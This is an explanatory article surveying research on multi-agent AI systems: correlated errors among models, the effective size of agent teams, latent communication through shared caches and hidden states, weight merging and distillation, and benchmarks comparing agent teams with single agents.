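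Overall, debate was no better than self-correction. The teams got about 10% of the arithmetic problems right before revising, 26% after debate and 28% after self-correction. The improvement seems to have come from having another attempt, not from anything the other copies contributed.

Bertalanič and Fortuna explain the loss of variety with a simple model of conformity. Each time an agent with a minority answer reads a colleague who holds the majority answer, it has a small chance α of switching. If every agent reads k colleagues in each of t rounds, the share of disagreement that remains is about

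(1 − α)ᵏᵗ

With α at 5%, reading four colleagues in each of three rounds would remove nearly half the disagreement. Reading two colleagues in each of six rounds would remove just as much, because only the product of k and t matters. In the experiments, different combinations with the same product led to similar levels of agreement, though the match was looser when agents revised only once.

The pair also let the correlation vary with team size, as ρ = cN⁻ᵝ. When β is zero, the effective team size cannot exceed 1/c. For debate, β was close to zero on all three sets of questions. For self-correction on arithmetic, β was about 0.25. The effective team size then has no fixed ceiling, but doubling it would take roughly 16 times as many agents.

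Low variety isn't always a fault. In one test, a version of Qwen that reasons at length before answering got 87% of the multiple-choice questions right on its own, and five debating copies had an effective team size of 1.02, so most of their agreement must have been on correct answers. A better test of redundancy is whether agents get the same questions wrong. By that measure, the ceilings on arithmetic were even lower, at about 1.1 for debate and 1.4 for self-correction.

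Some questions are harder than others, which makes agents' errors coincide even without conversation. Bertalanič and Fortuna therefore adjusted for how often agents had answered each multiple-choice question correctly before revising. The remaining correlation was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after the placebo. Debate had made the agents more alike, beyond the weaknesses they already shared.

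Mixing models helped a little. The researchers combined Qwen with two other small models, Meta's Llama and Mistral's Ministral. In debating teams of 30, the mix raised the effective size from 1.8 to 2.25 on arithmetic and from 1.12 to 1.34 on the multiple-choice questions. Their fitted formula gives larger improvements, with a ceiling of 2.85 on arithmetic, but it overestimates what teams of 30 achieved, so the measured gains are a safer guide.

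The experiments are better evidence about small models than about the best ones, because most of the models had seven or eight billion weights. A larger version of Qwen and a light version of Google's Gemini gave even more uniform answers, but no team consisted of leading models. The agents had no tools, and within each condition they worked from the same kind of prompt. A firm that gave its copies different documents and tools would probably get more independent answers.

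### Do different models make different mistakes?

A firm could also run models from several developers, much as it might recruit from several universities, but models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the errors of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

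Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies made them. Kim and colleagues suggest that newer models may be converging. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Forecasts show a similar pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), models from three leading developers made predictions on 568 questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. By Kish's formula, three models whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.1.

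Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how correlated errors affect a majority vote. Nine models from seven developers read pairs of sentences and judged whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which gives an effective team size of 2.2. The models' majority vote was right 72% of the time, about the same as the best single model, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%.

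Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges who all agreed would almost never have been wrong. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike, and weighting their votes by accuracy hardly helped.

Panels of ten people had effective sizes of 4.0 to 5.8 across three sets of questions, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. This probably overstates the human advantage, because Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing from the same 100 opinions that defined the correct answers. Many of the sentence pairs were also ambiguous, so some of the answers counted as model errors may have been reasonable readings that most of the 100 people didn't share.

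The effective size also depends on what we measure. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 models on questions from the same collection. When they counted only right and wrong answers, the panel was worth about two independent votes. When they measured how well it reproduced the spread of human opinion, it was worth 2.3 to 3.8 people. When they counted the different ways the models' answers departed from that spread, the figure was 4.2 to 6.5. All three results are far below 32, but a firm that wants a range of views would get more from the panel than one that wants a verdict.

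Li and colleagues also improved small panels of five or seven models by replacing one or two of the most accurate members with models that ranked between 15th and 32nd. By the third measure, the panels' effective size rose by 25% to 56%, and their accuracy rose slightly, by at most 1.1 percentage points. As in Hong and Page's simulation, less able but different members helped.

A panel with a small effective size can still be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of models and prompts to judge product labels for online shops. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family of models and 0.34 between families, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

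By contrast, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that voting did worse than the best single model on a test of Colombian law. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, but this is little evidence that any of them knew the answers the majority missed. If each question had four options, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

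### Do copies have the same ideas?

A firm could also ask each copy for a different suggestion and keep the best one. This works poorly if the suggestions are alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests, which have many good answers. Each model tended to repeat itself, and different models often produced very similar responses, sometimes with long stretches of identical wording.

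Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined some of these results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Their analysis contradicted the best-known example, that models asked for a metaphor about time nearly all produced one of two ideas. They also objected that the original study had compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests, since answers to one request will always resemble each other more, whoever writes them. They still found some extra similarity after a fairer comparison, and they left open whether the hivemind is real.

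A comparison with people who answered the same requests avoids that objection. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) made one for 23 models in 13 languages, using a similarity score that is 1 when software detects no difference in meaning between two answers. Two answers from the same model scored 0.86 on average, two from different models 0.75 and two from different people 0.66. So a firm would get more variety by switching models than by asking the same model again, but less than by asking different people.

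These scores aren't correlations in quality, so we can't use them directly in the earlier formula for the best of many suggestions. Suppose, as an invented example, that an exceptional model's suggestions average 140 and an ordinary person's average 100, both with a standard deviation of 20. If 100,000 copies of the model made independent suggestions, the best would average about 228. With a correlation of 0.8 between suggestions, the best would average 179. If the judge's ratings also had a correlation of only 0.5 with true quality, the suggestion the judge chose would average 160. Copying the best worker would still put the firm far ahead of a similar crowd of ordinary people, but mainly because each copy's suggestions average 140 rather than 100.

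The firm could also copy its best judge, but that judge may share the suggesters' blind spots. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark the answers of others, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It also underrated more accurate models, marking them down where they were right and it was wrong. A judge like this would be least reliable on ideas beyond its own ability, where the firm needs it most.

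Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably increased the variety of a model's responses, so shared weights don't completely determine what copies suggest. Variety is most useful where a firm can test the results without relying on a judge, as programmers can with some code. If each attempt at a program has an independent 1% chance of passing a sound set of tests, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 attempts are almost certain to produce one. But if the model lacks an idea that the program needs, the chance on each attempt may be close to zero, and another 100,000 copies will mostly fail in the same way.

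## Can AI systems pass on thoughts and skills without words?

AI agents in a team mostly communicate in text. One agent writes a message, and software adds it to another agent's context window, where that agent reads it like any other document. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of alternatives to text, describes a typical team in which a planner proposes a strategy, a critic comments on it and a coder edits the plan. People can read every message, which helps them find where a team went wrong.

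Even in text, agents exchange information much faster than people do. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) timed two very small models on a single chip. One wrote 80 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or about 2,700 words a minute. The other read 332 tokens in 0.03 seconds, or about 470,000 words a minute, roughly 2,000 times as fast as a person reads. Models read faster than they write because they can take in a finished message all at once but have to write one token at a time.

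Fast reading makes it easier to gather many people's knowledge in one place. A manager would need 167 hours to read comments from 10,000 employees at one minute each. An AI manager reading at the small model's speed would need about five minutes. (A more capable model needs far more calculation per token, but its owner can spread the work over many chips.) However, the comments would total about 3.2 million tokens, and a context window of a million tokens would hold less than a third of them.

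A window of that size holds about 750,000 words, which would take a person more than 50 hours to read. The model can look back at the exact wording of any sentence in it, which no human reader could do from memory. But models overlook details more often in very long texts, and when a session ends, they lose whatever is in the window unless somebody has saved it.

Writing is still the slow part, and the sender still has to put everything into words. Latent communication avoids both problems by passing one model's internal numerical states to another.

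### What one model can hand to another

A language model turns text into lists of numbers and works on those:

1. It looks up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding.
2. The list passes through a stack of layers. Each layer changes it, using information from earlier tokens, and the list that comes out is the token's hidden state at that layer.
3. To make earlier tokens available to later ones, each layer also calculates a key and a value for every token. A later token produces a query, which the layer compares with all the earlier keys. It then blends in the values whose keys match best.
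4. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one.

In "The pump stopped because it overheated", for example, the query for "it" may match the key for "pump", so information about the pump becomes part of the hidden state for "it". The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the model stores them in a key-value cache to avoid calculating them again.

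Picking a single token discards information. If a model gives "March" a probability of 60% and "May" 35%, its message may contain only "March". The reader won't learn that May was a serious possibility unless the sender adds that to the message.

A program can instead copy the sender's cache and put it in front of the receiver's own, layer by layer. The receiver then carries on as if it had read the sender's text itself. This only works if the two models have the same number of layers, the same number and length of keys and values, and the same way of marking positions in a text. *KVMARK* (2026) notes that caches fit whenever the agents share an architecture, meaning the same layout of layers and connections. But *See What I See, Know What I Think* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that separately trained models with the same layout can still represent things differently, a problem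 that copies of one model don't have.

### Why a larger message need not contain more

Caches are very large. Take a model with 80 layers, each with eight key-value heads, which are parts that calculate their own keys and values. If each key and each value has 128 numbers and each number takes two bytes, one token needs

80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes

The first 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value, and the second is the number of bytes in each stored number. The product is about 330 kilobytes, or 2.6 million bits. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries at most log₂ 128,000, or about 17 bits, so its cache entry is more than 150,000 times as large.

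The cache for a 1,000-token message takes up 328 megabytes, compared with about two kilobytes for the tokens. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could send the cache in less than 0.03 seconds, while an agent writing 50 tokens a second would need 20 seconds to write the message.

Although the channel's capacity is 2.6 million bits, the cache doesn't contain that much extra meaning. The sender calculates its cache from the text and its own weights, so the same text always gives the same cache, apart from rounding errors. A 1,000-token text carries at most 17,000 bits, so its cache does too. A receiver with the same weights could rebuild all 328 megabytes by reading the text.

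If the models differ, a cache can contain information the receiver couldn't have computed itself. For example, a larger model's cache may encode a connection in the text that a smaller model wouldn't detect.

A cache can also contain reasoning that the sender never put into words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) describes a model, Coconut, that used its last hidden state directly as its next input instead of choosing a token. One such state could represent several possible next steps at once. Without the cache, a copy could reproduce this reasoning only by repeating the calculation.

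### What copies gain from sharing their caches

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system that combines hidden reasoning with cache sharing. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver were all copies of the same model. The first three reasoned in hidden states for up to 80 steps and passed on their caches, and only the solver wrote text. The system needed no extra training.

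Zou and colleagues calculated that reasoning without words could in theory be 236 to 471 times as efficient as text for the models they used, if those models represent ideas in a particular, simple way. The measured gains were much smaller. Teams using LatentMAS generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens than teams that used text and finished about four times as fast. The researchers also reported accuracy up to 14.6% higher, but the average gain over text for teams working in sequence was 2.8%.

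Higher accuracy doesn't prove that the receiver used what the sender had worked out. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested this by giving LatentMAS's sender four facts, each linking a made-up name and code word. The receiver saw only a code word and had to choose the matching name.

With the sender's cache, the receiver, an eight-billion-weight version of Qwen3, got all 500 questions right in each of three runs. With a cache about irrelevant names, it got 23% to 25% right, about the same as guessing. With the cache from a different question, it gave that question's answer about 64% of the time. So the caches passed on facts, and the receiver relied on them even when they were the wrong ones. The receiver also got all 500 right when the facts were in its prompt as ordinary text, so latent communication was no more accurate here.

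On standard tests, where the receiver can read the question itself, the content of the cache hardly mattered. The same model got 93.7% of school mathematics problems right whether its cache came from the right question or a different one. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 percentage points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have needed a normal-looking cache in that position, regardless of which question it came from.

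*Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) found more mixed results with LatentMAS. On hard mathematics problems, messages raised the accuracy of a four-billion-weight model by 15 points. Messages from a different question still raised it by 8.3 points, so the relevant content accounted for the other 6.7. On easier problems, messages from a different question lowered accuracy by 6.2 points and relevant content added back 5.2, for a net loss of one point. Both effects on the easier problems reversed with an eight-billion-weight model. The tests used only 100 and 60 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

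Latent messages therefore seem most useful when the sender has information that the receiver lacks. Human groups do badly in this situation because members don't know which of their facts the others need. A cache passes on everything the sender has read, so the sender doesn't have to choose. Forwarding the original documents would do this too, but the receiver would have to process them again.

### Can models of different designs share states?

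Fu and colleagues built Cache-to-Cache, a system that translates between different models. Both models read the same question. A small network called the fuser, trained without changing either model, then converts the sender's cache into the receiver's format and adds it to the receiver's own cache. The fuser also learns to leave alone any layers where this doesn't help.

A receiver with 0.6 billion weights answered 41% of a set of science questions correctly on its own, 49.5% with written advice from a sender of about the same size, and 54.5% with Cache-to-Cache. Across four tests and three senders, Cache-to-Cache beat written advice by 3 to 5 points on average. In one timed comparison, Cache-to-Cache took 0.45 seconds and written advice took 1.6 seconds.

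Most of this improvement didn't depend on the sender being a different model. When Fu and colleagues used a second copy of the receiver as the sender, which added no extra knowledge, accuracy on the science questions still reached 52.5%. Training the fuser had apparently improved the receiver's accuracy by itself, while the written-advice method involved no training.

Cheng and colleagues also tested Cache-to-Cache with their invented facts. The receiver got 114 to 117 of 500 questions right with the correct cache and 104 to 126 with a cache from another question, so the researchers detected no transfer of the facts. This doesn't refute the gains on ordinary tests, because Fu and colleagues had trained the fuser with both models reading the question, but it does mean that a channel can raise scores without being able to pass on a simple fact.

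Chen and colleagues had better results when only the sender had seen the question. They began by deleting parts of a cache passed between two copies of one model. When the receiver could also read the question, keeping 10 of the 288 parts gave 88% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 92% for the full cache. When the receiver couldn't read it, accuracy stayed low even with 150 parts.

They concluded that a translator should preserve as much of the cache as possible. They first trained one to reproduce the cache the receiver would have made from the same text, then trained it to help the receiver answer questions. Paired with an eight-billion-weight sender, a four-billion-weight receiver that hadn't seen the questions got 91% right in school mathematics, 82% in competition mathematics and 94% in science. Under the same conditions, Cache-to-Cache got at most 3% of the competition problems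 right with any of their pairs of models.

The translator had been trained on these kinds of question. On a general knowledge test that it hadn't been trained on, all six pairs of models did better with text when both models could read the question. On medical questions, five of the six pairs did better with text.

Chen and colleagues also tested a team of three agents on 7,241 questions that each required facts from two documents. Two agents each read one of the documents before the question existed, and a third received both caches and answered. When the first two used an eight-billion-weight model and the third used a four-billion-weight model, 56% of answers matched the correct one exactly, compared with 24% when the first two forwarded their documents as text. A single four-billion-weight model that had all the documents scored 36%. The translator had been trained on this task too, which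 probably explains part of its advantage.

A model can also send a much smaller message to a different model. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the sender passes on up to 400 steps of its hidden reasoning. For each step, it sends a weighted mixture of at most ten tokens and 32 labelled measurements of an intermediate hidden state. The receiver rebuilds these using its own numbers. The whole message has about 17,000 labelled numbers, whereas the cache of a single token in the 80-layer example has about 164,000.

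This method beat text on all seven tests, by 1.3 to 8.6 points, when the sender was an eight-billion-weight Qwen3 model and the receiver was a four-billion-weight one. The gain was smaller between different families of models. A small Llama model got 75 of 198 graduate-level science questions right with latent messages from Qwen3, 73 with text and 40 alone. It got 69 when the 32 measurements came from a different question. The sender can take more than 32,000 hidden steps before it passes anything on, so a short message doesn't always mean less computing.

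Models of different designs can therefore share states, but so far researchers have shown this mainly with small models, and usually after some preparation for each pair. A firm with ten different models would need 10 × 9 = 90 translators of Chen and colleagues' kind, because each works in only one direction. Communicating in text requires no translators, and neither does sharing states between copies of one model, but copies also make the most similar mistakes. An AI organisation may have to choose between members that communicate easily and members that think differently.

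### Might words be better after all?

*What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that AI workers will exchange internal states with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". But Patel notes in a footnote that having to put a thought into tokens may be useful, because it forces the sender to compress information into an insight. He compares this to leaders who make their staff keep things simple. The tokens wouldn't have to belong to any human language.

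Uncompressed caches do become unwieldy. Suppose each of ten agents adds 20,000 tokens to the cache it received and passes on the result. With the 80-layer model, the last agent's cache would be about 66 gigabytes, and most of it might be irrelevant to that agent's task. Ten written summaries of 500 tokens each would take up less than two gigabytes of cache once the agent had read them.

Several recent methods therefore send less data. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) compresses the cache of each agent's prompt before passing it on, keeping only 10% to 20% of the positions, according to *KVMARK*. Zhang and Emu report that such compressed caches can match or outperform full ones on several tests. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) sends the cache of only one layer, which in the 80-layer example would reduce the data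 from 330 kilobytes per token to about four.

Less frequent communication can also help. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) found that a single late message was better than several rounds when each agent could work through its own evidence independently. Agents needed several rounds only when one agent's work depended on an earlier message from another.

These results support Patel's point that compression can be useful, though they don't show that tokens are the best way to compress. *StateBridge* (2026) converts hidden states into a form that the next copy can use as input. It also suggests that sending richer states isn't enough, because the next agent has to be able to use them.

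### How copies can pool what they learn

An agent can pass on what it has read and worked out in one session by sharing its cache. Lasting skills are stored in the weights, so passing one on requires changing another model's weights.

Whenever developers train a large model, copies of it already share what they learn without words. The developers put identical copies on many machines, and each machine processes different text and calculates how to adjust every weight to predict that text better. The machines then average their adjustments, and each applies the average to its copy. With two machines, if one would raise a weight by 0.03 and the other would lower it by 0.01, both raise it by 0.01. The copies are identical again after every step, and each has learned from text that only the others processed.

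Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argues that copies of a model can share far more knowledge by exchanging connection strengths than people can by teaching. If 10,000 copies each studied something different, all of them would know what any one had learned. People can't do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strength of a connection in one brain would be no use in another. A teacher has to produce sentences, and the student's brain has to adjust until she could have produced something similar. Hinton estimates that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, whereas copies of a large model can share trillions of bits at a time.

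For a model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, one exchange of adjustments is 16 trillion bits. A person speaking at 13 bits a second would need about 39,000 years to say that much. But as with caches, this figure measures capacity, which may exceed the new information sent. If the adjustments came from four million tokens of text, they could contain at most 68 million bits of new information. A sentence can also convey more than its bit count suggests, because the listener already knows so much.

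Hinton's argument is strongest for tacit skills, because copies of a model can share the effects of practice without anyone describing them.

Averaging works best if the copies stay almost identical. Sending 16 trillion bits over a 100-gigabit-per-second connection takes 160 seconds, far too long to do after every step. Developers therefore need much faster connections, or they let each machine take many steps between exchanges. Taking many steps lets the copies drift apart, and their average may then work poorly.

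Developers can also merge the weights of models that have learned different skills. A firm might train one copy in law and another in programming, then average their weights. The skills can interfere with each other. If legal training raises a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and programming lowers it to 0.42, the average is 0.50 and both changes disappear. Developers can reduce such conflicts by ignoring small changes, or by keeping only the changes in the majority direction when a weight rose in some copies and fell in others. Even so, a merged model is often somewhat worse at each skill than the specialist was. Merging usually fails completely if the models started from different random weights, because their weights don't correspond to each other, much as the connections in two people's brains don't.

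Another method, distillation, trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). It works between models of different designs, because the student needs only the teacher's text. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on text from R1, its much larger reasoning model. The student learns more from each example if the training data also includes the probabilities the teacher gave to other tokens. For instance, the data might show that the teacher wrote "March" but gave "May" a probability of 35%.

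Distillation resembles human teaching, but on a much larger scale. A teacher model could write a million worked examples of 1,000 tokens each, which would take a person about 26 years to read full-time. The student model may also learn the teacher's mistakes, and it can learn only the skills the examples demonstrate.

### Do models learn from each other while they work?

Patel imagines a central AI that sends out specialised copies and continually absorbs what they learn. He cites Tesla's driving software as a precedent, since it learns from the records of millions of drivers. With language models, developers usually fix the weights before release, collect data while people use the model, and train a later version on some of it. So what one copy learns can reach the other copies' weights only in the next version.

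Updates can be much more frequent for a narrow task with clear feedback. In 2025 the company behind the code editor Cursor said it was retraining its autocomplete model several times a day, based on which suggestions programmers accepted. This is harder for a general-purpose agent, because it may take months to find out whether its advice was good.

Continual learning also creates risks that fixed weights avoid. New training can damage old skills, and private information from one customer could reach another. If one copy learned something false, every copy would learn it. Developers would also have to repeat their safety tests, because the model in use would no longer be the one they had tested.

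Copies can already pool some of what they learn by writing it down. If 10,000 agents each wrote a 100-word note every day, each day's notes would total about 1.3 million tokens, more than a million-token context window can hold. Software can search the notes and give each agent those that look relevant, but an agent facing an unfamiliar problem may not know what to search for.

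## Do teams of AI agents today do better than one agent?

A team of agents can divide a job and check one another's work, but it has to spend part of its computing budget on messages. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested whether the benefits outweigh this cost. They gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tools, instructions and limits on computing, and changed only how the agents worked together:

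- A single agent did the whole task.
- In an independent team, three agents worked separately, and an aggregator joined their results without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a managing agent called an orchestrator divided the task among three others and checked their results, for up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debated for three rounds.
- A hybrid team had an orchestrator, but its members could also message each other directly.

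They tried all five arrangements on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. They tested all nine models on four of the benchmarks, but only eight on the other two because Anthropic had withdrawn one. That makes 260 combinations of model, benchmark and arrangement.

| Tasks | Success rate of one agent | Change with a centralised team | Change with an independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
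| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +0.2% | −35% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −1.2% | −11% |
| Fixing faults in software | 52.2% | −3.1% | −14.9% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Decentralised teams did best at finding information on the web (+9.2%) and at office work (+5.6%). The average effect across all six benchmarks and every kind of team was −0.3%. That average doesn't predict the effect on any particular task, because the gains in finance roughly cancel out the losses in crafting.

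### Why teams helped with finance and failed at crafting

Financial analysis can be divided into separate tasks. To assess a merger, one agent could read the news about regulators, another could read the companies' official filings, and a third could work out how the merger would affect operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent had to do these searches one after another, and it often stopped before it had searched widely enough.

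Crafting is a serial task. To make a wall from diorite, a type of stone, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks onto the crafting grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft. The first two contributed nothing, since looking up a recipe is instantaneous and every agent could see the inventory.

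Splitting a fixed token budget among agents made this worse. The agents had about 4,800 tokens of reasoning per task on average. If three agents share that equally, each gets 1,600, and if each uses 600 for messages (an invented figure), it has 1,000 left. None of them can then follow a line of reasoning that takes 2,000 tokens, though a single agent could. Single agents took about seven turns per task, centralised teams 28 and hybrid teams 44. Single agents also achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams, so the equal budgets evidently didn't cover all the tokens used.

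Members of a team also have to condense what they know into messages. A single agent keeps its whole record of the task in one context window, but a team member knows only as much about a colleague's work as the colleague wrote down. Human organisations lose information in the same way when one department reports to another.

Mistakes also spread, especially in independent teams, where nobody checks an agent's work before it goes into the final result. Kim and colleagues estimated that errors grew 17.2 times in independent teams but only 4.4 times in centralised ones, where the orchestrator could catch them. These figures come from counting tokens in the agents' records and measure the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63% of tasks, only 1.2 times the 53% that single agents failed. The aggregator also didn't try to choose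 between conflicting results, so the 17.2 partly reflects a poor way of using three agents. A simple vote might have removed some of the errors.

Central checking did help with one common mistake, forgetting something the agents had already established. Single agents made this mistake 16% to 25% of the time, depending on the task, and centralised teams 8%. However, hybrid teams misread messages, duplicated assignments or lost track of each other's progress 12% of the time, compared with 2% for centralised teams, apparently because hybrid teams had more communication channels.

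### Do good agents still need a team?

The finding that attracted the most attention was that adding more agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A stronger agent leaves fewer mistakes for other agents to correct, but coordinating the team takes just as much work.

Kim and colleagues derived the threshold from an equation that predicts success from the model's general ability, the task and the type of team. In that equation, the main effect of adding agents is proportional to

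0.040 − 0.236P

where P is how far a single agent's success rate is above average, in standard deviations. This is zero when P is 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%, and negative above that.

The threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so its true value could be zero or negative. The 0.236 is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues say that their finding survives this stricter test, but the coefficient that survives is a different one, which mainly reflects that tasks that are easy for one agent are also easy for a team.

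The table also contains exceptions. On office work, decentralised teams did better than single agents, even though single agents were already above the threshold. Single agents were below it on command-line tasks, yet centralised teams did considerably worse than they did. Crafting fits the rule, but teams probably failed at it because the task was serial, not because single agents were good at it.

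The threshold has done better as a rule of thumb. It correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each involved only 20 tasks. In the journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues call the threshold a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

The equation has modest predictive power, explaining about 37% of the variation in results that weren't used to fit it (R² = 0.373). A simpler version, using only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explained 36%, so the coordination measurements added very little. The full equation correctly predicted the best arrangement in 87% of left-out cases from the same benchmarks, compared with 20% for guessing. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on three newer models, it predicted that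 the hybrid team would be best for all three and was wrong each time.

### Is it teamwork or just extra attempts?

Five agents that each answer a question twice call the model ten times. If they beat one agent that answered once, the discussion may have helped, or they may have benefited from more attempts. A fairer comparison gives the single agent several attempts and takes a vote among its answers.

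Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this standard to nine published studies. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 comparisons that could also be made against repeated attempts. In 53 of these, the team's advantage disappeared against repeated attempts. Across the nine studies, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points less accurate than single agents given several attempts or a matched budget.

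One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues (2025), illustrates the problem. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. The debate therefore lost about three of the points gained from the extra attempts, though it looks like a 4.5-point improvement when compared only with a single answer.

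The debate was also far more expensive. Suppose K agents answer in T rounds, and in each round after the first they read everyone else's latest answer. If r is the share of tokens in a single attempt that belong to the answer and not to the question, the debate uses as many tokens as

KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

separate attempts. With five agents, two rounds and r at one half, that is 20 attempts, four times as many as the vote used. Ten agents would use as many tokens as 65 attempts. The K(K − 1) is there because every agent reads every other agent, which is the same growth in pairs that makes large groups of people expensive to coordinate.

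Discussion can hurt strong agents more than weak ones. Suppose each round corrects a fraction a of the agents who are wrong and misleads a fraction b of those who are right. If a fraction p were right before the round, this changes by

a(1 − p) − bp

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). With a at 10% and b at 5%, that point is 67%. A team that starts at 50% improves to 52.5% after one round, but a team that starts at 80% falls to 78%. This could help explain why good agents gain less from a team. The model assumes, though, that agents are equally easy to mislead however many of their colleagues are right, and a stronger model might well be harder to mislead.

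Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also proved that if all the agents have read the same material, their messages can't add information about the answer. The messages can still prompt more thinking, but a single agent could use the same computing power to think for longer. Messages can add information only if the agents know different things. Suppose three agents each see a different toss of a coin and have to say whether the total number of heads is odd. One agent can only guess, and so can two who share what they saw, but if all three share, they can be certain.

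Other experiments with equal budgets have mostly favoured the single agent. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes work by Tran and Kiela, who found that with the same number of reasoning tokens, one agent used information more efficiently than agents that passed each other summaries. The result held for three families of models on questions that require several facts. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen* (2026) compared a single agent with a team after both had gone through the same process of improvement. With equal numbers of calls to the model, the team was 1.5 points ahead, a difference well within chance (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much computing, the two tied at 73.9%.

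The strongest evidence on the other side comes from a task with a million steps, which researchers completed without error by giving each step to a separate agent. According to *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, no single agent comes close. An agent that averaged one mistake per 100,000 steps would have about a 0.005% chance of completing a million steps without a mistake. If three such agents voted on every step, and their errors were independent, the chance of a mistake anywhere in the task would be about 0.03%.

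Each agent in such a system also has little text to take into account, so it is less likely to overlook something. Splitting a serial task can therefore make it more reliable, even though it can't make it faster. The crafting teams didn't benefit because their tasks took only a few steps, and they divided the work by role instead of giving each step to several agents. The method needs small, precisely defined steps, which most office work doesn't have.

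### What happens as agent teams grow?

Most of these experiments used three to five agents. Wu and colleagues tested from one to 32 agents on eight web-development tasks, keeping the instructions, roles and model the same. Teams of about eight used the fewest tokens per agent, but the total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew.

The experiment doesn't establish that eight is the best size for a team. If four agents used 1,000 tokens each and eight used 900 each (invented figures), the average per agent would fall, but the total would rise from 4,000 tokens to 7,200. The experiment also measured only tokens, so it doesn't show whether the larger teams built better applications or finished sooner.

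Kim and colleagues did measure success with different numbers of agents, up to nine. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. They also estimated that n agents take about

2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

turns to complete a task, so doubling a large team would more than triple its turns. The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. It is a rough guide, because the researchers fitted it to averages for small teams, and teams of the same size differed a good deal.

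To reduce this overhead, Wu and colleagues tried Brooks's arrangement for programmers, which is modelled on a surgical team. A coordinator divides the work among specialists, who mostly communicate through the coordinator. Eight agents organised this way need seven links, compared with 28 if every pair communicates.

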